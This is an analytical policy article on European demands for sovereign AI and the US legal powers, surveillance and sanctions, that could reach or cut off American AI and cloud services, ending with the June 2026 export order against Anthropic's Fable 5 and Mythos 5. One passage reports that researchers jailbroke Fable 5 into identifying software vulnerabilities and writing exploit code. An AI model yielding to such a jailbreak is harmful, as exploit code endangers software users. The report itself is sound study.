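# European demands for sovereign AI and the fear of US extraterritorial control

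## What sovereign AI means and why European governments ask for it

In European policy, "sovereign AI" roughly means an AI system that a government or company can keep running, and keep private, whatever a foreign state orders. That state is usually the United States, because American companies supply most of the cloud computing that European public bodies and firms use, and American law can reach those companies even when their machines are in Europe. The phrase has no settled definition, and in *Digital sovereignty*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Burwell and Propp (2026) observe that each party to the debate defines it to suit its own case.

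### How a model reaches its users

A trained AI model is stored as a file of weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted until the model produces useful output. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Although training a leading model takes months and a great deal of money, copying it takes about as long as copying any other very large file.

A deployed copy is a set of model weights running to serve users. A popular model has many deployed copies, often in several countries, and stopping one does not affect the others.

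Most people use AI through hosted access, which means they send their questions over a network to a model that the developer or its cloud partner runs. The user never holds the model's weights. The operator processes every question, can close a user's account, and can replace the model overnight. The operator usually also runs other software around the weights, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and can change that software just as quickly.

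An on-premises installation runs on hardware that the customer owns or controls, but it may still contact the supplier for licence checks, updates or repairs. An air-gapped installation has no connection to the supplier or the public internet, so somebody has to physically carry in each new version.

### Who supplies Europe

Running a large model takes a data centre with specialised chips, and most customers rent that capacity from a cloud company. European officials most often cite figures from the memorandum to the European Commission's draft regulation, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (CADA, 2026). According to the memorandum, three non-EU "hyperscalers", or very large cloud companies, control over 70% of the European cloud market, while the share held by EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not changed since. Propp (2026), in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act*,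 names the three companies as Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google. A European Parliament study, reported in *Cloud* (2026) by the German trade magazine Digital Magazin, puts the European share at 13%.

These percentages cover all cloud services, so they measure dependence on cloud providers, not on the companies that make AI models. *Cloud* reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in September 2026 that Europe need not develop the most advanced AI itself to draw the most value from it. If the Commission keeps to that position, the most capable models in European offices will probably still come from abroad. Burwell and Propp quote a 2024 report on competitiveness in which Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, similarly concluded that it was too late for the EU to build systematic challengers to the major American cloud providers.

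### Four meanings of "sovereign"

People who call a service sovereign may mean any of four things. The first is location, meaning that the data and the machines holding it are in Europe. The second is ownership, meaning that Europeans own the provider and every holding company above it. The third is operation, meaning that people in Europe who answer to a European employer run the service from day to day. The fourth is technology, meaning that Europeans control the service's model, software and hardware.

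Suppose a German ministry uses an American model in a Frankfurt data centre run by the German subsidiary of an American cloud company.

The service passes on location, since the ministry's documents stay in Germany as long as the subsidiary keeps its word. CADA would create grades of sovereignty, and by Propp's reading the lowest is open to EU-based subsidiaries of American firms. The Frankfurt service could therefore probably compete for a good deal of public business under a European label.

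The subsidiary is a German company with German staff, but it fails on ownership because its parent is American. France and Germany have agreed on a criterion for ownership based on where the top holding company has its headquarters. The criterion is in their joint paper of June 2026, which Germany's digital ministry, the BMDS, published with *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026). Having an American parent also weakens the protection that storing data in Europe seemed to offer. According to *Cloud*, the University of Cologne advised the German interior ministry that the CLOUD Act, an American statute of 2018 on access to data held abroad, covers data in European data centres.

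Operation is harder to judge than location or ownership, because a buyer can determine it only by inspecting how the provider works. A service is European in operation, regardless of who owns it, if staff in Frankfurt, for example, hold every administrator account and could keep it running without a connection to the United States. It is not European in operation if engineers in the United States take over at night and send each software update.

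The service also fails on technology, because the developer trained the weights in the United States and keeps the original file. The developer decides what the next version will do and whether it will be available in Frankfurt.

A salesman and a critic can therefore disagree about whether the Frankfurt service is sovereign and both be right under different definitions. The Dutch government calls the commercial use of this ambiguity "sovereignty-washing". To stop it, the government has asked the EU for a common definition with layers ranging from moderately autonomous to fully sovereign.

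The four properties also vary independently. If a German-owned company takes over the data centre and its staff, ownership and operation become European while the model stays American. Running a French model on the American company's machines would reverse the result. The Franco-German paper accepts that strength in one dimension can make up for weakness in another, depending on the context. Clifford Chance's *Deconstructing and achieving digital sovereignty for Europe* (2026) goes further. It treats sovereignty as a spectrum on which customers adjust contractual, physical and technical controls according to risk, and argues that buyers should ask which controls they have before they ask which country a product comes from.

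Trading one property against another makes sense only if both protect against the same danger. Storing data in Europe may reassure a ministry that worries about who reads its files, but it doesn't keep the service from being stopped, which more European governments have worried about since 2025.

### From surveillance to interruption

The older worry dates from 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how extensively the US National Security Agency intercepted Europeans' communications. Burwell and Propp describe the court cases that followed. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the arrangement under which companies sent personal data to the United States, and in 2020 it struck down the replacement, both times because it found that Europeans' fundamental rights lacked protection. A third arrangement, adopted in 2023, survived a first challenge in September 2025, but the challenger has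 appealed. Throughout these years the complaint was that Americans could read European data. Technology companies usually responded by offering to store data in Europe, as Microsoft and Amazon did for certain kinds of business customers' data.

In 2025 the debate turned to whether the United States might cut off services that Europe relies on. That February the Trump administration imposed sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, who then lost the use of American payment cards and online shops. Early that year it also briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine and, according to press reports, threatened the country's access to Starlink, the satellite internet network, during talks over minerals. None of these episodes involved a European government's cloud contract, but they showed an American administration using, or ready to use, the withdrawal of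 a service as pressure. European politicians began to call that power a "kill switch". By April 2025 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had publicly promised that the company would go to court against any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe.

At that point, it was reasonable to question how much weight such a scenario deserved. In February 2026, Clifford Chance warned against giving too much weight to improbable "doomsday" cases, in an article that draws most of its examples from Microsoft's products and promises. On 12 June 2026, nine days after the Commission published CADA, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models made by the American developer Anthropic. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans*, a lawyers' commentary, says the sudden suspension of a leading American model gave the sovereignty agenda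 a prominence that no policy paper could have.

When the concern shifts from surveillance to interruption, buyers have to demand different things. A government worried about surveillance wants its data out of reach, and it can argue about storage, encryption and disclosure law. To guard against interruption, it needs a service that keeps working after the American company stops cooperating, whether by choice or under orders. That depends on who operates the service and who controls the technology. These two properties are the hardest for an outsider to check, and control of the technology is the one Europe is furthest from having.

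### How the northern states came round

France pressed the sovereignty argument for years before most of its neighbours accepted it. According to Propp, France began urging an industrial policy for European cloud companies more than five years ago, but free-market northern governments, including Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark, obstructed it at EU level.

The dispute became concrete in talks over an EU cybersecurity certificate for cloud services. France wanted the certificate to guarantee that foreign law could not reach providers holding the most sensitive government data. InCyber's *They should help finalise the EUCS standard within the Cybersecurity Act* reports that Spain and Italy sided with France, while a group of smaller countries led by the Netherlands opposed it. In December 2022 eleven governments, including those of the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Ireland and Poland, presented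 a joint paper, the Council of the EU's *Perspective on cloud certification and data sovereignty under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), to the other member states. Germany did not sign it. In 2024 Belgium, which then chaired the Council, proposed a compromise without the restrictions on foreign ownership, which dismayed the French. The EU had still not adopted the certificate when the Commission published CADA two years later.

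In July 2025 the Dutch cabinet adopted a paper that asked for a single European definition of cloud sovereignty and for more weight on sovereignty in public purchasing, according to NL Digital Government's *Non-paper on strengthening cloud sovereignty adopted* (2025). In 2026 the Dutch government blocked an American company from buying the firm that runs the country's national identity system, and cited the CLOUD Act as a reason. At a summit in Berlin in November 2025, an Austrian minister announced that every EU member state had signed a declaration on digital sovereignty, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). After the Commission presented CADA, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said Germany and France were "perfectly aligned" on the subject, according to Agence Europe's *EU member states say tech sovereignty package is moving in the right direction*. Reinier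 van Lanschot, a Dutch member of the European Parliament and one of the two members steering CADA through it, warned in November 2026 that Europe's critical systems run on other people's technology and that "someone else can switch it off", as quoted in the law firm Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026).

The northern states have come to share France's worry, but they agree less with France on the remedy. Neither the Berlin declaration nor the Franco-German paper is legally binding, and the paper also leaves out defence and national security. It would allow providers from "trusted" partner states under certain conditions, whereas the stricter French position had sought to exclude foreign control altogether. Wildberger praised CADA but also warned against another layer of bureaucracy. In early 2026, Burwell and Propp found that member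 states still disagreed about whether sovereignty requires exclusive European control or managing risk alongside partners.

European governments want sovereign AI to build up domestic industry as well as out of fear of US control. Draghi's report had persuaded many of them that Europe was falling behind because it lacked its own technology companies, and excluding foreign firms from sensitive contracts creates customers for domestic ones. Propp reports an estimate by OVHcloud, a French provider, that it needs 15% of Europe's public-sector purchasing to be protected from foreign competition to grow large enough. A government can sincerely hold both motives, but the industrial one favours European ownership whether or not that makes a system harder to cut off, so the two need separate tests.

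In its strongest form, the demand for sovereign AI is that nobody outside Europe should be able to access or control the system. If the model is American, this excludes its developer too. But the developer may learn after release that the model helps people break into computer networks, or that one of its filters fails. It would then want to shut down the deployed copy (stop power) or replace the copy or its safeguards (update power). A developer has both powers when it hosts the model itself. An air gap around a copy in Frankfurt would block a shutdown command sent on Washington's orders, but it would also block the same command sent by the developer for safety reasons.

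## American legal powers over data held abroad

The German ministry in the earlier example keeps its documents and its questions to the model on a server in Frankfurt. An American investigator can seek them by serving an order on the cloud company in the United States, without going to Germany or asking a German court. The company must then retrieve the data if it can. Lawyers call this compelled disclosure. American intelligence agencies have further powers that don't depend on a suspected crime, and they can use one of these without the company's help.

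### What the CLOUD Act requires

Until 2018 it was unclear whether an American warrant reached data stored in another country. Microsoft had refused to hand over emails it kept in Ireland, and the dispute was before the US Supreme Court when Congress passed the CLOUD Act. According to *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020), a legal paper on the Act, the law made the case moot by amending the 1986 statute that governs such demands.

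The central rule, section 2713 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose a customer's communications and records within its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. Storing data in Frankfurt therefore gives no legal protection by itself. The rule covers companies that carry electronic communications and companies that store or process data for customers. A cloud company running a model for a ministry is probably in the second group, although Congress set these categories in 1986, long before anyone sold such a service.

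Demands for data come from federal or state authorities, usually ones investigating a crime. To get the content of communications, an authority normally applies to a court for a warrant. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, told a parliamentary inquiry that a judge must find probable cause to believe that the data contains evidence of a specific, serious crime within American jurisdiction (French National Assembly, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). As written, the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* is somewhat looser. If the authority notifies the customer first, it can obtain content from a storage or processing company with a subpoena, or with a court order based on "specific and articulable facts" that make the data relevant to a criminal investigation. For account records, such as names, session times and means of payment, a subpoena is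 enough and nobody has to notify the customer.

Before it has any of these, the authority can tell the provider to preserve what it holds for 90 days and can renew that request for another 90.

The ministry may never learn of the warrant, because the government does not have to notify the customer and can ask the court for a gag order that forbids the provider to tell anyone. The court must grant the order if it finds reason to believe that disclosure would endanger somebody, cause a suspect to flee, lead someone to destroy evidence or intimidate witnesses, or otherwise seriously jeopardise the investigation. The U.S. Code sets no maximum length for a gag order, which lasts as long as the court "deems appropriate".

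A provider can object, but the most clearly defined ground for objecting is unavailable in most European cases. Under the CLOUD Act, a provider has 14 days to file a special motion claiming a conflict with foreign law. It must reasonably believe that the customer is neither an American nor a US resident, and that complying risks breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. The judge then weighs American and foreign interests, the penalties the provider faces, the customer's ties to the United States, and whether investigators could get the information another way. While the motion is pending, the provider must keep the data but usually doesn't have to hand it over.

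Only a government that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States can qualify. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, notes that the agreements in force are with the United Kingdom and Australia. In the Frankfurt case, the company would have to rely on comity, an older doctrine that lets American judges consider another country's interests. The Act left that doctrine in place, but the automatic pause applies only to the special motion.

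### Intelligence collection

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States without an individual warrant, as AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) explains. A special court approves the programme once a year, and companies must then help with surveillance of the targets the agencies choose. The agencies target hundreds of thousands of people a year, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). A European official is a plausible target for this surveillance, though not for a criminal warrant, because the agencies don't have to suspect him of a crime.

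The section expired on 12 June 2026, by coincidence the day of the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's models, but collection has continued. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that the court had renewed its approval in March and that the law allows the programme to run until that approval ends on 17 March 2027. Grayer, Kim and DeChalus (2026), in *FISA*, reported for CNN that telephone and internet carriers had warned that they could not be expected to bear the legal liability after the expiry. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, who campaigns for reform of the law, told KIOS that companies must still comply and that refusal could cost them $250,000 a day.

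In November 2026 some senior Democrats wanted to renew Section 702 before the new Congress met. One plan was to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Their opponents mainly want officials to need a warrant before searching the collected material for information about Americans, which would not help the Frankfurt ministry. Even if Congress let the programme end in March, the older parts of the surveillance act would remain in force. Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) notes that these parts allow court-approved surveillance of individual targets.

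Executive Order 12333 covers collection that the government carries out itself. Chavez gives the example of tapping networks abroad, which needs no provider's help. Changing provider is a poor defence against this, because the agencies could intercept traffic to a German-owned data centre as readily as to an American-owned one. Strong encryption and good network security matter more than who owns the provider.

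President Biden limited some of this surveillance in Executive Order 14086, which requires it to be necessary and proportionate and gives foreigners a way to complain. The 2023 arrangement for sending European personal data to the United States depends on that order. A later president could revoke the order without asking Congress.

### The conflict with European law

A company that obeys an American warrant may break European law. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court's order to hand over personal data can be recognised or enforced only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on mutual legal assistance. Article 48 still allows transfers on the regulation's other grounds, so not every disclosure is illegal. But a warrant served directly on an American parent company bypasses the treaties, and unless another ground applies, the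 company has to break either American or European law. The GDPR also protects only personal data, so Article 48 doesn't cover the ministry's prompts if they concern a weapons purchase and mention no identifiable person.

Since 18 August 2026 the EU's e-Evidence regulation has let European investigators send orders directly to service providers, including companies based outside the EU. American "blocking statutes" restrict what US providers may give to foreign authorities, so a provider can also be caught between a European order and an American prohibition. De Bilbao cited the regulation to French deputies as evidence that democracies are converging on the same method. She has a point, since the EU now claims a power much like the one it objects to. The European complaint is stronger when it is about dependence, because American companies hold far more European data than European companies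 hold American data.

An agreement between the EU and the United States could settle both conflicts and give providers the special motion they now lack. Participants in an expert workshop described in DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) said that negotiators had made substantial progress before the US administration changed in 2025, but the talks have since frozen.

### What the companies have admitted and disclosed

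On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing heard two Microsoft France executives (French Senate, *Convocation*, 2025). The questions concerned data that reached Microsoft through UGAP, the central purchasing body for French schools, town halls and other public bodies, according to Heise's *Not sovereign*. A senator asked Anton Carniaux, the company's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French authorisation. He answered, "No, I cannot guarantee that" (it-daily, *Legal Director confirmed*).

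Carniaux was describing a legal obligation, and his answer was not evidence that Microsoft had handed over French public data. The answer became famous because an executive of an American provider had said under oath what critics had argued for years. It follows directly from the statute, so any honest representative of Amazon or Google would have had to say the same.

The National Assembly's inquiry questioned representatives of all three companies about this under oath on 13 May 2026. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked repeatedly whether they would have to hand over French data once a judge had rejected their objections. De Bilbao replied that Microsoft contests such demands in court, and offered a fuller answer in writing. Amazon's representative called the question hypothetical. Google's said the company cooperates when a judge asks, whether the judge is German, Canadian,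 Chilean, American or French.

De Bilbao said that Microsoft had never disclosed data from a European public administration, and that it had one case involving a private company in the past three years. Arnaud David of Amazon Web Services said that no request of any type, including secret ones, had led the company to give the US government data belonging to businesses or governments outside the United States. Google's representative could give only a range of 0 to 500 for the number of demands under the surveillance act.

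The published reports show that the figure for private companies isn't zero. According to Chavez, Microsoft's report for the second half of 2025 records the disclosure of an enterprise customer's content in Europe, and this may be the case de Bilbao meant. The figures suggest that companies rarely disclose European business customers' content in response to criminal demands. They reveal much less about intelligence collection, because American law lets companies report national security demands only in broad ranges and after a delay. A range of 0 to 500 could mean no demands or several hundred. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the National Assembly's inquiry, doubted that anyone could give exact totals when some demands are secret. He remarked that the two American laws would serve no purpose if the reassurances were complete.

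### Where the power runs out

Suppose the ministry moves to a German-owned provider that has a branch in New York. The CLOUD Act can apply to foreign providers too, and its provision on objections expressly includes them. An American court would need jurisdiction over the German company, which is easier to establish through a branch than through a separate subsidiary because a branch is legally part of the company. The court would also have to find that the company controls the data. An order served on the German company through its branch could reach data held in Frankfurt, whereas one served on a separate American subsidiary with no access to the German systems might produce nothing.

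A European operator may instead run its service on licensed American software. Selling software doesn't by itself give the seller possession of the data customers process with it. In France, Orange and Capgemini run a service called Bleu on Microsoft technology, and de Bilbao testified that Microsoft has no shares in it and no operational control. If that is accurate, Microsoft should have little to disclose in response to an order. But the American company may again have control of some data if its engineers can open files during remote maintenance, or if the software sends it logs containing prompts. The operator's own business in the United States would also matter, for the same reason as the German provider's branch.

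Encryption can defeat a legally valid order. If a ministry alone holds the keys to its stored files, the provider can hand over only unreadable data. Provider-managed keys offer weaker protection because the provider may be able to use them. Even when the ministry holds the keys, encryption generally doesn't hide metadata, such as who used the service and when.

They also help less with an AI model than with an archive, because the model has to process each prompt in readable form. Suppliers try to solve this problem with confidential computing, in which the processor decrypts data only inside a protected area that the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to inspect. Chavez judges that the technique is making progress on the problem for running trained models but does not yet solve it completely. David told the French deputies that Amazon's Nitro hardware prevents the company's staff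 from reading customers' data. A ministry that relies on such a system still has to trust its design, which it usually cannot check in full.

What a warrant can obtain depends largely on what the provider keeps. If the provider stores prompts for a month to look for misuse, a warrant can reach all of them in readable form. A provider that deletes each prompt after answering has little stored material to disclose. Deletion protects less against Section 702, which can compel a provider to assist with continuing surveillance. The surest protection is for a ministry to run the model on its own hardware and send nothing back to the supplier.

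### Reading data is not stopping a model

The CLOUD Act requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose information. Section 702 and Executive Order 12333 authorise the government to collect it. None of them allows the government to stop a model or change how it behaves. If an order arrived, the Frankfurt service would keep answering questions, and the ministry would probably not notice any change.

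These powers therefore explain the demand for local hosting by operators beyond the reach of American orders much better than they explain the demand for copies that nobody abroad can switch off. A European operator could run an American model and accept updates, or even a shutdown command, over a connection that carries no prompts or logs back to the developer. The data would be reasonably safe from compelled disclosure, and the developer could still update the model or shut it down. However, an update could in principle add a function that sends data out, so a careful operator would inspect each one before installing it.

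European officials often conflate the fear that Washington could obtain European data with the fear that it could cut off services. When Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology sovereignty, presented the proposals that included CADA, she promised that nobody would have a "kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. At the same press conference, she singled out the CLOUD Act as an obstacle for American providers. But the Act gives Washington no such switch, as Chavez points out. The legal power to cut off a service comes mainly from American sanctions and export controls.

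## Cutting off a service by sanctions or export controls

A cutoff occurs when a provider ends or degrades a service, either on a government's orders or by its own choice. This could happen to the Frankfurt ministry in three ways. The US government may order the cloud company or the model's developer to stop serving it. Either company may stop for its own reasons. Or a provider may keep the service running but withhold updates, security fixes and technical help, so that the service gradually becomes less safe and less useful.

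A provider can cut off a service without being ordered to. Chavez cites SpaceX, which limited Ukraine's use of Starlink on its own authority. Providers also police their own terms of use. Microsoft has investigated Israel's defence ministry under standard terms that forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Customers can partly protect themselves against this kind of cutoff by negotiating notice periods and a right to move their data elsewhere.

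Slow degradation has had less attention, but the US government has dealt with it before. When it banned the products of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, it let American users keep receiving updates for a time. It also granted licences so that existing networks built by the Chinese equipment maker Huawei could keep running. Chavez points out that officials could have refused to do either.

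### Why a contract cannot prevent an ordered cutoff

Sanctions usually rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Once the Treasury Department designates a person or organisation, American companies may no longer do business with them. The ban can cover computing as well as money. American sanctions on Russia already extend to certain cloud services, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 order.

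The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department decide which American technology may go abroad. The department can require a licence for a listed customer, a destination, a type of use or a category of user, including people of a given nationality, and then refuse it. Existing rules also let it revoke a licence without notice.

Suppose a German ministry's contract guarantees five years of uninterrupted service, and the US government then sanctions the ministry. The American provider may owe damages in Germany if it breaks the contract, but it faces prosecution at home if it honours it. Almost any company would rather pay the damages. JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* puts the criminal penalties for serving a sanctioned official of the International Criminal Court at up to twenty years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

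Chavez thinks contractual promises can slow a cutoff, make it harder to hide and give the customer's side grounds to challenge it. Microsoft's pledge to fight a suspension order in court could do all three. But unless a judge puts the order on hold, Microsoft has to comply while it litigates.

A threatened measure can have an effect even if it is never imposed. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank, which would have cut off its access to dollars. The next day MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss decision to revoke its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure. MBaer was already in serious trouble with its own regulator, so the threat probably hastened its end but was not the only cause.

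### The International Criminal Court

The case Europeans cite most often began on 6 February 2025, when President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In May, Associated Press' *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (2025) reported that Khan had lost access to his email and bank accounts. According to Africanews' *US sanctions on ICC prosecutor cripple tribunal's work* (2025), court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

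Who disconnected Khan is disputed, and Microsoft has had to correct its own account. In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft (2025) said it had been in contact with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never suspended its services to the court. The statement did not make clear who had made the decision. On 10 February 2026, Hugh Milward, a senior Microsoft executive, told a House of Commons committee that the decision had been the court's and "not Microsoft's" in substance, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

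Microsoft later asked Parliament to change the record because the testimony was inaccurate. Chavez writes that by then reporting had indicated that the company had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose all service. If so, the court may have given up one account to keep the others, which would explain how Microsoft could say it had never stopped serving the court. Either way, the court, which was not itself under sanctions, came close to losing its email because of sanctions on one employee.

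Washington then sanctioned four of the court's judges in June 2025, two deputy prosecutors and two more judges in August, and another two judges in December, bringing the total to eleven people, including Khan. In September 2025, Reuters reported that Trump was considering sanctions on the whole court. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, told JusticeInfo that the sanctions on individuals had made the court's work harder without stopping its investigations, but that sanctioning the whole court would "bring things to a halt".

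A company that provides "services" or "material support" to a sanctioned person risks prosecution, and nobody outside the US government knows exactly what those terms cover. A cautious supplier therefore has a reason to withdraw more services than the law requires, which lawyers call overcompliance. The Dutch government, as the court's host, has been talking to its technology suppliers to prevent this.

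On 31 October 2025 the court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company. The court depended on US companies for more than office software. Microsoft helped build the prosecutor's evidence system, which includes a document-review platform from a Chicago company and an evidence store from a Boston one. JusticeInfo found that the court was still working with Microsoft after the announcement, but could not establish how far the move had progressed.

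The court is an unusual customer because the US administration objected to specific cases it was pursuing and wanted to obstruct them. Washington has no comparable dispute with most European ministries. The court's experience is therefore weak evidence that Washington will cut off an allied government, but good evidence that sanctions on a few individuals can disrupt their institution.

### The order of 12 June 2026

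Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. A person close to the company told Freifeld of Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

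Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it. The government learned of the researchers' report.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington and 11:21 p.m. in Frankfurt, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Freifeld reported that Lutnick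 cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. But Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order covered a French engineer on a temporary visa in California as well as one in Paris. Late that evening, Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Customers using Fable 5 through an Amazon data centre in Frankfurt would therefore have lost access too.

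The ministry would still have had a working AI service, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models, but switching to one of them could take some work. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that internal tools and automated agents might be calling the suspended models without their users knowing, and that a replacement might need fresh validation before a company could rely on it.

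Anthropic complied with the directive but disputed the reason for it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the jailbreak narrow and objected to the recall of a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It later tested other models on the same material. Several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstrated. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company's position. Anthropic had a commercial interest in these test results, but it named the models so that others could repeat the comparison.

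Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Some observers suspected another motive. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had blacklisted the company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* mentions speculation that the government was singling the company out, but offers no direct evidence. European customers lost access to the models regardless of the motive.

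### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Using one to restrict every foreigner's access to an AI model was new, and lawyers doubted that the law allowed it.

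Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds that Commerce invoked. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The regulation fits the stated worry about those two countries, but it is a strange basis for excluding Germans and Canadians.

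A more basic difficulty is that export law regulates the movement of goods, software and technology, while a user of a hosted model receives only answers. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country, but a Fable user never sees the weights or the source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export control bureau had advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the underlying technology was not transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the bureau lacked it.

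Commerce could argue that access sometimes amounts to a transfer. A competitor can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of using. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds the argument weak because the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude the machine-readable version of a program, even though programmers can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, answering a prompt should not count as a deemed export just because distillation is possible.

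These doubts apply much less to weights. According to the essay, access to the weights is probably a release of technology, and sending the file to a European operator looks far more like an ordinary export than answering a question does. If a buyer insists on holding the weights, Commerce would therefore have a stronger legal basis for blocking their delivery, or that of a new version. Once the file has arrived, though, a ban on further exports would not by itself stop the copy from running.

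A blanket ban would have been no easier to impose under sanctions law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act exempts "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. Washington therefore has a stronger legal case for cutting off a named person or organisation, as it did with Khan, than for withdrawing a hosted model from all foreigners at once.

On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires for emerging technologies (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Kessler told the House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not need one.

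On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Even a strong legal case would have been little help to a customer who needed the model the day after the letter arrived.

### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved group as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by them, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. When the controls ended, Anthropic was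 still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more of its American and foreign partners.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming, which European users would notice too. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic presented these as its own commitments, so it is unclear how far Washington made them a condition of lifting the order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce".

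The government also influenced releases without formal orders. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to release its forthcoming GPT-5.6 only to a small number of approved partners at first. OpenAI agreed but said it didn't believe such a process should become the long-term default (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). A delayed release also leaves foreign customers without a model, although it doesn't take away one they already had.

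The June order points to a different risk from the one the court faced. It named no target and did not exempt allies. The US government could issue a similar order if it believed a new American model was too dangerous to circulate, even without a quarrel with Germany. Officials have kept that option open. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary process for sharing new models with the government before release.

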